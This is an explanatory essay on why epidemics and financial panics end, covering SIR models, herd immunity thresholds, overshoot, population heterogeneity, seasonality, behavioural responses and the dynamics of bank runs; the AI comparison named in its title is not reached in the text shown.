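# What ends epidemics and financial panics, and whether AI-driven harms would end the same way

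## What it means for an epidemic or a panic to end

An epidemic is a sudden rise in cases of a disease above what is normal for the place and season. A banking panic is a rush by the customers of many banks to turn their deposits into cash. Both grow through the same kind of feedback. People with influenza can infect others, who can then infect more. When customers empty their accounts, the bank has less cash left, which gives the remaining customers a reason to withdraw theirs. Sooner or later the growth stops, and scholars disagree about why. Their disagreement bears on whether harm done by AI systems, or by people whose reach AI has increased, would stop for similar reasons.

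An epidemic or a financial panic starts to decline when each infection or withdrawal leads, on average, to less than one more. Suppose an outbreak has 100 current cases. If each case infects two more people on average, the next two rounds bring 200 and then 400 cases. If each infects only 0.8, the next three rounds bring 80, 64 and 51. Withdrawals decline in the same way if 100 of them prompt only 80 others. The decline can still be long and harmful. At 0.8, the original 100 cases lead to about 400 more before the outbreak ends.

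### The terms for outbreaks

A child who has had neither measles nor the vaccine is susceptible, meaning they can still catch the infection, while a classmate whose vaccine worked is immune. The simplest standard model of an outbreak sorts everybody into susceptible, infected and removed. Removed people have recovered or died and no longer infect anyone.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody takes precautions. If a new cold reaches an office where no one is immune and each sick worker infects three colleagues, R0 there is 3. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average at a given moment, taking into account immunity, season and precautions. Once two-thirds of the staff have recovered and become immune (the herd immunity threshold for this office), two of the three colleagues a sick worker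 would have infected are, on average, immune, so Rt is 1. If some sick workers also stay at home, Rt drops below 1 and cases fall.

An Rt below 1 makes the end of an outbreak likely without making it quick. Linton, Lovell-Read and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Epidemics End?*, compare a simulated outbreak to a series of coin tosses in which the next event is either an infection or a recovery. In one simple model, each infected person infects others at rate β and recovers at rate γ, and when cases are few nearly everybody else is susceptible. The reproduction number is then β/γ, and the expected time τ(i) until the last of i cases has gone satisfies

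$$\tau(i)=\frac{1}{(\beta+\gamma)\,i}+\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}\,\tau(i-1)+\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}\,\tau(i+1), \qquad \tau(0)=0.$$

The first term is the wait for the next event, which is either a recovery or a new infection. The other two terms are the time remaining after that event, starting from one case fewer or one case more, each weighted by its probability. With a reproduction number of 0.8, the odds that the next event is a recovery are only 5 to 4, so a shrinking outbreak can grow again for a while by chance.

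### Four ends of an epidemic

People use "the end" to mean at least four different events. The earliest is the peak, when new infections stop rising because Rt has fallen to 1. The number of people infected is highest around then, so much of the illness and death may still be to come. A dip in reported cases doesn't guarantee that the worst is over either, since cases can rise again.

Local elimination comes later, if at all. Linton and colleagues define it as zero new cases in a given place for a set minimum period, achieved through deliberate effort and with little risk that the disease will return. It is hard to confirm that there are no new cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) treats a national Ebola outbreak as over after 42 days without a reported case, which is twice the longest incubation period. One modelling analysis in Linton and colleagues' review found that 42 days give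 95 per cent confidence that the outbreak is over only if health workers detect about 79 per cent of cases. Another analysis recommended waiting 63 days. The virus can also survive for months in the semen of men who have recovered, and travellers can bring it back. These problems arose in Liberia, where the WHO declared Ebola over in May 2015, again in September, and a third time in January 2016, when it added that it expected more flare-ups.

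Measles in the Americas shows that an epidemic can end in different senses at different times. Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025, after the virus had circulated there for at least 12 months (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2025). Canada declared its outbreak over on 19 October 2026, but according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), it must still show 12 consecutive months without transmission to regain the status. On 17 November 2026 PAHO withdrew the same status from the United States, which had held it since 2000, and from Mexico and Bolivia. Bolivia was well past its peak by then, judging by its health minister's statement that day that cases had fallen 83 per cent during the year, which CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* reported.

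Eradication is permanent and worldwide. Its practical attraction is that precautions can stop, whereas a country that has merely eliminated a disease has to keep watching its borders and vaccinating its children. Smallpox is the only human disease that anyone has eradicated. (The word "extinction" needs care here. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, lists it after eradication in a hierarchy of outcomes, while modellers use it for any disappearance from one place, even a brief one.)

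Much more often a disease becomes endemic, meaning that it persists at a fairly steady level and people stop regarding it as an emergency. Influenza has done this repeatedly. When the WHO moved the 2009 swine flu pandemic into its "post-pandemic period" in August 2010, it said it expected further cases and outbreaks. PAHO uses a narrower test for measles, which it calls endemic in a country when the same lineage of virus has spread there without a break for 12 months or more, whether or not the number of cases is steady. Confirmed cases across the Americas were about four and a half times as high in mid-November 2026 as a year before, so measles was endemic by PAHO's test in countries that also had an epidemic of it.

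### Endings as social decisions

If most diseases never reach zero cases, somebody has to decide what level of disease counts as the end of an epidemic. The historians Charters and Heitman (2021) start from this problem in *How epidemics end*, part of an Oxford project on the subject. They argue that an epidemic's end is as much a social and political negotiation as a biological event, and that it comes at different times for different groups.

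People have treated epidemics as over while the disease was still present. John Graunt, who analysed London's death records in the seventeenth century, held that a plague epidemic ended when plague deaths returned to their usual rate, which was above zero. In April 1712 Frederick IV of Denmark declared a plague epidemic over with a day of prayer and reopened the city gates, although people were still falling ill. Many households resisted a Danish royal order to burn the bedding of the sick because bedding was expensive, deaths were already falling, and they considered the epidemic over. In 1849 Queen Victoria's government gave thanks for the retreat of cholera in a week when 11 Londoners died of it.

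An epidemic can end in one place and continue in another. Western Europe's last major plague outbreak struck Marseille in 1720, but the disease survives among rodents elsewhere and still causes scattered human cases. Cholera still follows war and economic collapse in poorer countries, although popular histories end its story at a London water pump. In Oxford Arts Blog's *Fireworks or fizzling out* (2021), Charters described three ways epidemics have ended: people learn to live with the disease, as with influenza; it moves to another part of the world, as plague did; or medical treatment makes it manageable, as with HIV/AIDS in some countries. She proposed the moment when people resume their social habits as a general marker of an epidemic's end. That marker can mislead, and she noted that Londoners returned to the city too early after one seventeenth-century plague.

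This account explains well why restrictions lift and attention moves elsewhere, but it is weaker on why cases fell in the first place. No declaration in Liberia stopped the virus from spreading. Charters and Heitman acknowledge this gap. They list better nutrition, sanitation, changes in rat populations, climate and quarantine as possible reasons plague retreated from Western Europe, and judge that probably no single factor was both necessary and sufficient. They also distrust histories that credit one dramatic act, such as removing the pump handle, and their warning applies to any theory that explains endings by a single cause.

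### The terms for banks

A deposit is money that a bank owes a customer and has promised to pay out on demand, such as last month's wages in a current account. The bank lends the money out rather than keeping it in a safe. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey, who manages a small savings institution, tells a frightened crowd of customers that he has lent their money to their neighbours for houses. The crowd has started a run, which Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* defines as a large volume of withdrawals all at once. If customers of other banks in town saw the crowd and rushed to withdraw their money too, the town would have a panic, meaning runs on many institutions at the same time.

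A bank is liquid if it can pay out cash now, and solvent if its assets are worth at least as much as it owes. A homeowner with no debts and an empty current account is solvent but not liquid, so she can't pay a plumber who wants cash this afternoon.

A shortage of cash can make a solvent bank insolvent. For example, an imaginary bank owes $1,000 to each of 100 depositors. It has $10,000 in cash and sound loans worth $95,000 if it waits for borrowers to repay, so it is solvent because its assets exceed the $100,000 it owes. On an ordinary day, five customers withdraw their money. If all 100 come on the same morning, the bank must sell its loans at once, and buyers who can see its difficulty offer 80 cents on the dollar, or $76,000. Together with the cash, that pays the first 86 customers in full and leaves the last 14 with nothing. So even a customer who knows that the loans are sound has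 a reason to be early. The standard economic model of runs, by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, is based on this advantage of going first.

A bank run, or even several, does not always become a systemic crisis. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, and Signature Bank lost about a fifth of its deposits over the next two days. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) count 164 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. They exclude the American failures of 2023 because early intervention kept the runs from spreading through the system.

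### Three ends of a panic

The most visible end of a financial panic comes when withdrawals stop, but it is also the easiest to misread. The economic historian Elmus Wicker, writing on American panics between 1873 and 1933, found that people returned their cash to the banks after earlier panics but did not in 1930 and 1931. Depositors still did not trust their banks after each rush stopped in those years. Hoards of currency grew fast during each panic, levelled off at a higher amount, and grew again with the next shock.

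Withdrawals can also stop because banks refuse them. In 1873, 1893 and 1907, banks partly suspended convertibility, meaning they temporarily would not freely exchange deposits for cash. Employers struggled to pay wages, and currency traded at a premium over bank deposits. For those employers, the panic ended when payments resumed. Some banks closed altogether, but Wicker found that a surprisingly large share of those that shut in six cities during July 1893 reopened within three months. He took this as a sign that they had been solvent all along.

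Lending may take much longer to recover. In *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2019) collected bank share returns from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016 and examined what followed large falls. Credit shrank persistently and output fell below its potential. Both also happened after "quiet" crises, in which bank shares collapsed but no panic broke out. This correlation cannot prove that bank losses caused the shortage of credit, but it makes it hard to believe that lending recovers simply because a run has ended.

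### How infection differs from financial contagion

Economists borrowed the word "contagion" from medicine, but financial panics don't always spread the way infections do. An infection passes from one person to the next, which takes time. Someone who catches influenza typically becomes infectious after one to three days, and someone with measles after about 8 to 13. Doubts about banks can spread in the same way, when depositors at one bank see a run on another and wonder about their own. But as Money and Banking points out, they can also arise everywhere at once. When asset prices fall broadly, customers of many banks have reason to worry on the same day, because none of them can see exactly what their own bank owns. The slide in oil prices that began in late 2014 was a shared shock of this kind, and it damaged banks in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad.

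The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Guests who fall ill after eating the same contaminated wedding meal did not infect one another. Wicker judged that shocks to banks' assets dominated the American panics of 1873 and 1884, while contagion played a far larger part in those of 1893 and 1933. Still, the difference affects how each can end. Isolating a sick person prevents the cases that person would have caused, but closing a weak bank after a common shock does not remove doubts about the other banks. In a panic, the authorities may also have hours to respond instead of weeks.

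Rival explanations of how outbreaks stop attribute the fall in Rt below 1 to a shortage of susceptible people, the season, ordinary people's caution, or organised control by public authorities. For panics, one explanation emphasises ready cash, usually from a lender of last resort, a body such as a central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will. Another is that a panic ends only when somebody has covered the losses behind it. A third is that it ends when depositors no longer doubt that their bank will pay them.

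## The view that outbreaks end by running out of people to infect

On this view, an epidemic stops because it leaves too many people immune for the infection to keep spreading. Kermack and McKendrick (1927) expressed this idea mathematically in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. In their susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, an outbreak can end while some people are still susceptible, and R0 largely determines how many.

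### The model step by step

The simplest version of the model tracks three shares of a population, which add up to 1: the susceptible (s), the infected (i) and the recovered (r), who are permanently immune. It leaves out births, travel and precautions, and assumes people mix at random.

One infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible. Because only a share s of people are, the daily number is βs, and all the infected people together cause βsi new infections. They recover at a rate γ, so the average infection lasts 1/γ days. If β is 0.5 and the infection lasts four days, for instance, an early case infects two people, and R0 = β/γ = 2. The three shares then change as follows:

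$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta s i,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta s i-\gamma i,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\gamma i.$$

The infected share grows as long as new infections outnumber recoveries, which means as long as βs is larger than γ. Dividing both by γ turns this condition into R0·s > 1, where R0·s is Rt. Growth stops when s has fallen to 1/R0, and the share of people who are no longer susceptible is then

$$h=1-\frac{1}{R_0}.$$

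This is the herd immunity threshold. It is 50 per cent for an R0 of 2 and two-thirds for an R0 of 3, as in the office with the new cold. *Herd immunity* (Ashby and Best, 2021) puts the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, which gives a threshold of 92 to 94 per cent.

The model also yields the total number of people who catch the disease. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time from the problem and leaves

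$$\frac{ds}{dr}=-R_0 s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=e^{-R_0 r}$$

if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. When the outbreak is over, nobody is infected. Everyone who caught the disease is now in the recovered group, so if z is their share, r = z and s = 1 − z. Substituting these gives the final-size equation:

$$z=1-e^{-R_0 z}.$$

The last term is the chance of escaping infection. With an R0 of 2 and 80 per cent of people infected, the average person has had 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 contacts that would have infected a susceptible person. These contacts occur at random, so about 20 per cent of people have none.

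Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and keep putting the result back in. For an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.7 gives 0.75, which gives 0.78, and the answer settles just below 0.80. For an R0 of 3 it settles at 0.94, a little above the 90 per cent that Ashby and Best give. Kermack and McKendrick's original model was more general, because it let infectiousness change over the course of an illness. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that the same final-size equation holds for that model too.

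### Why so many people fall ill after the peak

With an R0 of 2, cases peak when half the population has caught the disease, but 80 per cent catch it in the end. The 30 per cent infected after the peak are the overshoot. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, about 1,500 are infected at the peak. They infect slightly fewer than one other person each, on average, so each round of infections is smaller than the last. But so many people are infected at the peak that another 3,000 catch the disease before the outbreak ends.

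| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Share infected by the end | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 15 | 93% | nearly 100% | 7% |

The overshoot is largest for moderately contagious diseases. Nguyen and colleagues proved that its maximum in this model is 29.8 per cent of the population, which occurs when R0 is about 2.15. A less contagious disease infects fewer people altogether, while a much more contagious one infects nearly everybody before the peak, leaving few to catch it afterwards.

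Immunity before an outbreak starts can prevent most of the overshoot. Kermack and McKendrick proved in 1927 that if the number of susceptible people is only slightly above the threshold, the outbreak infects about twice the excess. As the textbook chapter *The Threshold Theorem of epidemiology* explains, this is why outbreaks tend to stay small where susceptible people are sparse. In the illustrative town with an R0 of 2, an outbreak can grow only if more than 5,000 people are susceptible. If vaccination has left 5,200 susceptible, the excess is 200 and about 400 people fall ill, compared with about 8,000 without vaccination. So a vaccination campaign that narrowly misses the threshold still prevents nearly all the illness, whereas a population that reaches the same threshold through infection still has a large part of its epidemic to come.

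### Measles on the Faroe Islands

All of this assumes that people who recover stay immune. The best early evidence that immunity can last a lifetime comes from the Faroe Islands, a Danish territory in the North Atlantic. The islands had been free of measles since 1781. In early April 1846, a cabinetmaker who had sailed from Copenhagen fell ill with it, and within about six months some 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants had caught it.

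Peter Panum, a Danish physician who treated about 1,000 of the sick, asked in 52 villages who had fallen ill first, where they had caught the disease and when their rash appeared. Ten men from the village of Tjørnevig had joined a whale hunt at Vestmanna on 4 June and developed a rash on 18 June. Nearly everyone else in the village developed one about two weeks later. Because the villages had little contact with each other, Panum could often trace an infection to a single day.

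His most important evidence came from old people. He examined 98 people who had had measles in 1781, and none of them caught it again. Old age had not protected them, because every old person he knew of who had missed the 1781 epidemic fell ill when exposed to this one. Later exposure to the virus probably had not renewed their immunity either, because the islands had been free of measles for 65 years.

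*A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913) describes an outbreak that fits this pattern. Measles killed 326 of the 1,973 people on this Pacific island after a steamer called in January 1911. People over 45 suffered comparatively little, and the island's late chief had remembered measles spreading widely when he was a boy. The evidence is thinner here, though, because nobody seems to have checked which islanders had had measles before.

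The Faroes are weaker evidence that measles stopped because it ran out of people to infect. The lecture slides *Immuno-epidemiology and herd immunity to COVID-19* state that 99.5 per cent of susceptible islanders caught it in 1846, but Panum's own figures rule that out. He estimated that about 1,500 people escaped because their villages or households shut out anyone who might be carrying the disease. Some old people remembered from 1781 that isolation worked, and they organised it while the doctors still believed that measles spread through the air from village to village. So measles ran short of susceptible people in most places it reached, but elsewhere it stopped because people kept it out.

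### When some people are more exposed than others

The simple threshold can also be too high. Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, where they estimated R0 at about 2.3. The model's overshoot of 29 per cent was close to the estimate of about 30 per cent from antibody surveys. But Rt first reached 1 when only about 36 per cent of people had been infected, well below the 57 per cent threshold for an R0 of 2.3. Precautions could explain the early peak, as could differences in how easily people catch the disease and how many others they meet.

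In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, R0 is 3, and each of 200 sociable residents has six times as much contact with others as each of the 800 quiet ones. A sociable resident is therefore six times as likely to catch the disease and, once ill, infects six times as many people, and so contributes 36 times as much to its spread. If each quiet resident contributes 1 unit, the sociable group contributes 7,200 and the quiet group 800, for a total of 8,000.

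Rt falls to 1 when the people who are still susceptible add up to a third of the 8,000 units. With identical residents, this would take 667 infections. Here it takes about 297, because the disease reaches the sociable people first. By then, 144 sociable people and 153 quiet ones have caught it. The 56 sociable people who are still susceptible count for 2,016 units and the 647 quiet ones for 647, which together make a third of the total. This lowers the threshold from 67 to 30 per cent. Vaccinating people at random would not lower it, since it would not favour the sociable residents.

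Gabriela Gomes and her co-authors developed this argument during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022) derived formulas for the threshold when people differ in susceptibility or exposure, and found it lower than in a population of identical people. Other modellers also found a lower threshold, but disagreed on how much lower. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) calculated a threshold of about 40 per cent for COVID-19 after allowing for age and social activity. An extreme case in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, with an R0 of 2.5, has a threshold of about 8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for identical people.

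Estimates that far apart do little to help a health ministry decide whether the worst is over. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, accept that variation dampens epidemics but consider it almost impossible to measure.

A further objection is that the relief may not last, because people's social lives change. Someone who stayed at home through the first wave may be at parties by the second. Suppose that residents' habits in the illustrative town reshuffle completely after the peak, so that sociable people are no more likely to be immune than anyone else. About 70 per cent of residents are still susceptible, so Rt jumps from 1 to 3 × 0.70, or about 2.1, although nobody has lost immunity.

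Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, built a model around this possibility. They summarised the differences between people in a single number, λ, which they called the immunity factor:

$$R_t=R_0 s^{\lambda}, \qquad h=1-\left(\frac{1}{R_0}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

When the number of susceptible people falls by a tenth, Rt also falls by a tenth if λ is 1, which gives the usual herd immunity threshold, but by about a third if λ is 4. Using hospital and death records from New York and Chicago, the researchers estimated that λ was between 4 and 5 during the fast first wave. They put its long-term value at only about 2, based on studies of how many people each person meets. For an R0 of 3, these lasting differences between people lower the threshold from 67 to about 42 per cent. A first wave can stop after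 about 22 per cent of people have been infected, according to a press release that Lab Manager published as *COVID-19 Peaks Reflect Time-Dependent Social Activity, Not Herd Immunity*, but this protection fades as people's habits change.

Tkachenko and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in which people's social activity changed over about 150 days. The epidemic came back in a second and third wave and ended near the ordinary threshold. It barely overshot because the infections came in several smaller waves instead of one large one.

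New York and Chicago did have second waves the following winter. That fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because colder weather or looser precautions would also have raised Rt. The estimates of λ have a similar weakness because they come from weeks when stay-at-home orders were in force. Correcting for how much people moved around lowered New York's estimate from 4.5 to 4.1.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because even Tkachenko and colleagues' long-term threshold is well below what it would be if everyone were identical. They disagree with Gomes and her co-authors mainly about how much people vary, and estimated considerably less variation than her early COVID-19 work assumed. I find their caution more convincing for differences in social activity, which plainly change, than for biological differences such as a weak immune response.

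### How the supply of susceptible people recovers

Susceptible people also become more numerous through births, fading immunity and changes in the pathogen. To include births, let μ be the rate at which newborns replace people who die, and assume that every newborn is susceptible:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\mu-\beta s i-\mu s,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta s i-(\gamma+\mu)i.$$

The disease is endemic in this model when both shares hold steady. The infected share is steady when βs = γ + μ. Lives are so much longer than infections that μ is tiny beside γ, so this is very nearly the old condition s = 1/R0. Setting the first equation to zero then gives the infected share:

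$$s^*\approx\frac{1}{R_0},\qquad i^*\approx\frac{\mu}{\gamma}\left(1-\frac{1}{R_0}\right).$$

The share of people who are susceptible is therefore the same in the endemic state as at the peak of an epidemic, since Rt is 1 in both cases. In the endemic state, however, births add susceptible people as fast as new infections remove them.

For a hypothetical disease with an R0 of 15, a one-week infection and a 70-year lifespan, a country of 10 million would have about 670,000 susceptible people and 2,600 infected people at any time. About 133,000 people would catch the disease each year, nearly as many as the 143,000 born. The same calculation gives only two infected people at a time in a population the size of the Faroes in 1846. With so few people infected, transmission soon stops by chance, which helps explain how measles could disappear from the islands for decades.

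Overshoot delays the next wave. An outbreak with an R0 of 3 leaves only 6 per cent of people susceptible, and Rt falls to about 0.18. With the same 70-year lifespan, births alone would take about 24 years to bring the susceptible share back to a third, the level at which a new outbreak could grow. If immunity lasted five years on average, it would take less than two years. A disease with an R0 of 15 can start spreading again when only 7 per cent of people are susceptible, so births could make another outbreak possible in about five years, even if the last one had infected everybody.

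An outbreak still needs someone to bring the disease in. The Faroes had probably been vulnerable to measles for most of the 65 years before the cabinetmaker arrived. The authorities had dropped a quarantine rule against measles some years earlier, and Panum thought keeping it would have saved nearly 100 lives.

Ashby and Best describe faster ways to lose herd immunity. Protection against whooping cough fades, and influenza viruses change enough for people to need a new vaccine each year. Influenza strains sometimes mix their genes and produce a virus to which few people are immune, as happened with swine flu in 2009. Later waves are usually smaller than the first because some immunity remains, and they can shrink until the disease settles at its endemic level. Kermack and McKendrick had found in *Contributions to the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1932) that the steady states were stable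 in every case but one, in which the disease kept rising and falling in regular cycles.

Vaccination can keep a population's immunity above the threshold, but each new generation has to be vaccinated. Ashby and Best take the R0 of measles in Britain to be 15, which puts the threshold at 93 per cent. Vaccine uptake reached that level in 1992, and reported cases then stayed below 500 a year for a decade, compared with at least 200,000 a year before the vaccine. After false claims linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, uptake fell to 80 per cent in 2004. If only 80 per cent of the whole population had been immune, Rt would have been 3. Immunity fell more slowly than uptake because older people kept theirs, but several outbreaks followed and Britain lost its elimination status in 2018.

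A disease can also persist with Rt below 1 if travellers keep bringing it back. Aguilar, Arregui García and colleagues (2023), in *Endemic infectious states below the epidemic threshold and beyond herd immunity*, simulated 1,600 separate communities of 100,000 people with a reproduction number of 0.8. An infected person arrived in one of the communities every ten days on average. Each local outbreak soon died out, but in one run enough of them overlapped to keep the infection going for 171 days without a break. Herd immunity would keep such outbreaks small but would not prevent new ones.

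### How the season changes the threshold

Kermack and McKendrick's best-known example may not show an epidemic running out of people to infect. They fitted their curve to the 1906 plague epidemic in Bombay, and textbooks have reproduced the result ever since. But plague had returned to Bombay in a marked seasonal pattern every year since 1897, and it continued to do so until at least 1911. The time of year explains such a regular decline better than a shortage of susceptible people does.

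The model can account for seasons by letting R0 change over the year. For example, if a disease has an R0 of 2.4 in winter and 1.6 in summer, and 45 per cent of people are immune, Rt is 2.4 × 0.55 = 1.32 in winter and 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 in summer. Cases fall in summer and rise again when winter returns, unless enough people have become immune in the meantime. The immunity threshold is 58 per cent in winter and 38 per cent in summer, so the outbreak can grow all year if fewer than 38 per cent of people are immune, and it cannot grow in any season once more than 58 per cent are.

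For influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in small children, dry air is one reason for the difference. Both spread more easily when specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a given mass of air, is low. *Susceptible supply limits the role of climate in the early SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Baker, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites laboratory experiments and population studies as evidence of this for influenza. Low humidity is associated with longer survival of the influenza virus and may also affect how long droplets stay in the air, according to *Assessing the influence of climate on wintertime SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks*. Enteroviruses, however, often peak in summer.

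Yearly cycles can also come from the way people gather. *Assessing the influence of climate* lists school terms alongside climate as a cause of the cycles in chickenpox, influenza and RSV. In an older example, the chief civil officer of the Faroes told Panum that, in his 17 years there, influenza had always broken out two or three days after the year's first trading ship arrived, whether that was in March, April or May. Someone who knew only the dates of the outbreaks might have blamed the spring weather.

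Climate matters much less when nearly everyone is susceptible. In the illustrative example, with nobody immune, Rt would be 2.4 in winter and 1.6 in summer, so cases would grow in both. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used American case records to estimate how strongly humidity affects two coronaviruses that cause common colds, then simulated a pandemic in which the new virus responded to humidity like one of those viruses or like influenza.

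With no precautions, the simulated outbreaks were of similar size in New York, London and Delhi, despite their different climates. Outbreaks in southern hemisphere cities peaked only slightly later than those in northern ones, although their seasons are six months apart. If the virus was very sensitive to humidity, outbreaks in tropical cities were lower and longer, but still substantial. The susceptible share of the population affected the size of the peak far more than the climate did. Seasons began to affect the outbreaks only later, once many people were immune and Rt was close enough to 1 for a modest change in R0 to move it above or below 1.

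These results depended on borrowed estimates, since nobody yet knew how the new virus responded to humidity. But the main conclusion held under all three assumptions, and the same arithmetic applies to any new disease with an R0 well above 1 in every season. In the simulations, when precautions held R0 at 1.1 for some months, few people became immune, and lifting the precautions near the driest part of the year could produce a higher peak than taking none at all.

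## The view that outbreaks end because people and authorities act

Cases can fall while nearly everyone is still susceptible, because meeting fewer people or finding infected people early enough can bring Rt below 1. One version of this view credits ordinary people, who become more careful as a disease becomes more dangerous. The other credits public authorities, who isolate the sick, trace their contacts, impose quarantine and vaccinate. The difference matters most once cases are rare, because people become less afraid then, while a health department can keep working.

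### Caution that rises and falls with deaths

People avoided infection long before anyone could explain it. In *Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases*, Funk, Salathé and Jansen cite Boccaccio's account of people who shunned plague victims, and the villagers of Eyam in Derbyshire, who quarantined themselves to keep the plague from spreading. In the 1990s, hundreds of thousands of people fled a presumed plague outbreak in Surat, India. These examples show that people react to danger, but not how strongly or whether their reactions can stop an outbreak.

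Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, turned the reaction into a simple rule. They assumed that people cut back their activity as daily deaths rise, and that infections depend on the square of activity because every meeting involves two people. If everyone goes out half as often, only a quarter as many meetings take place. Together with immunity, this gives

$$R_t=R_0\,s\,e^{-kd}.$$

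Here s is the susceptible share of the population, d is the number of daily deaths and k measures how strongly people react. When nobody is dying, the last term is 1 and Rt depends only on R0 and immunity, as in the SIR model.

To illustrate, suppose a disease with an R0 of 3 reaches a country of 10 million people, where k is 0.01. While nearly everyone is susceptible, Rt is about 1.8 at 50 deaths a day, 1 at 110 and 0.4 at 200. Below 110 deaths a day the outbreak grows, and above 110 it shrinks, so deaths settle near that number. Setting Rt to 1 gives the height of this plateau:

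$$d=\frac{\ln(R_0 s)}{k}.$$

The plateau slopes downwards as people become immune:

| Share still susceptible | Deaths a day at which Rt is 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 110 |
| 80% | 88 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 40% | 18 |
| 33% | 0 |

Deaths reach zero only when two-thirds of the population is immune, the ordinary herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 3. Before then, a fall in deaths makes people relax, and Rt rises back towards 1. If the disease kills one in 200 of those who catch it, half the population will have had it after about 11 months. A more fearful population, with k twice as large, would have half as many deaths a day but take twice as long to reach that level of infection.

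Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, compares this reaction to a car's cruise control, which holds a steady speed uphill and down. He simulated COVID-19 in the United States with and without it, leaving out vaccines. Without it, deaths peaked at more than 30,000 a day and the epidemic was over within six to nine months. With it, the peak was about a tenth as high, but the epidemic lasted two and a half years. Caution reduced total deaths much less, from 1.49 million to 1.24 million, by preventing overshoot.

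Government measures can follow the same pattern as private caution. American states and cities tended to tighten restrictions when infections or hospital admissions rose and to loosen them when they fell, so Atkeson's rule covers both.

The rule explains the first slowdown better than the later waves. Across 103 countries and American states, Atkeson and his co-authors found that the median growth rate of daily COVID-19 deaths fell from about 12 per cent to zero within 30 days. After that, the link between deaths and transmission broke down, and they needed large unexplained adjustments to reproduce the later waves. This may be partly because people tire of precautions, which lowers k. People also react late, since deaths come weeks after the infections that caused them.

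### Weighing infection against lost activity

The exponential rule describes a reaction without saying why people would choose it. In the model of Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, each person picks a level of activity, q, that balances the benefits of work and company against the risk of infection. The benefit is q − aq², so every extra outing is worth a little less than the one before, and someone with no fear of infection would choose q = 1/(2a). If catching the disease costs C and a meeting with an infected person transmits it with probability p, people who have not yet recovered choose

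$$q=\frac{1}{2a+Cp\,\dfrac{s\,i}{s+i}}.$$

The fraction combines the share of people who are infected, i, with the chance that someone who has not recovered is still susceptible, s/(s + i). As in the simpler rule, people stay at home when the disease is common and return to normal as it becomes rare.

Dasaratha simulated a disease with an R0 of 2.5 and a 14-day illness. When people had no reason to avoid infection, 88 per cent caught it. When they considered infection as bad as losing three months of normal activity, 64 per cent caught it, and at six months, 61 per cent did. The herd immunity threshold for this disease is 60 per cent, so caution reduced the excess over the threshold from 28 percentage points to 4 and then to 1. Going from three months to six made little difference because infections were already close to the threshold. The slower epidemics took about two years, compared with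 three months for the fastest.

Other models of this kind find the same minimum for total infections, the herd immunity threshold. *Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people foresee the whole epidemic and that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. People reduce their contacts in proportion to the current number of infections and to the harm of catching the disease. When that harm is large, doubling it halves both the peak and the overshoot, but the population always reaches the threshold eventually. In *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), people adopt precautions as infections rise and gradually drop them again, which can produce several waves even though nobody loses immunity. If the precautions are effective enough and people keep them up long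 enough, total infections exactly equal the threshold.

Where births keep adding susceptible people, caution can lower the long-run level of infection without bringing it to zero. In the model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), awareness grows with infections and declines with fatigue. The infected share of the population settles at 1.55 per cent, compared with 5.76 per cent when nobody reacts.

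Caution can also weaken other measures, because people relax when those measures make going out safer. Suppose fear has cut everyone's activity in Dasaratha's model to a quarter of normal, which cuts meetings to a sixteenth. Masks then halve the chance that a meeting transmits the disease. People respond by raising their activity to 40 per cent of normal, which allows more than two and a half times as many meetings, and new infections rise by 28 per cent. In this model, masks increase infections whenever people have already cut their activity by more than half. If people consider infection as bad as losing six months of activity, this happens around the peak of a simulated outbreak with an R0 of 7, but never with an R0 of 2.5. The concern therefore applies to severe, very contagious diseases near the peak of an outbreak, and Dasaratha expects masks to work well when infections are low.

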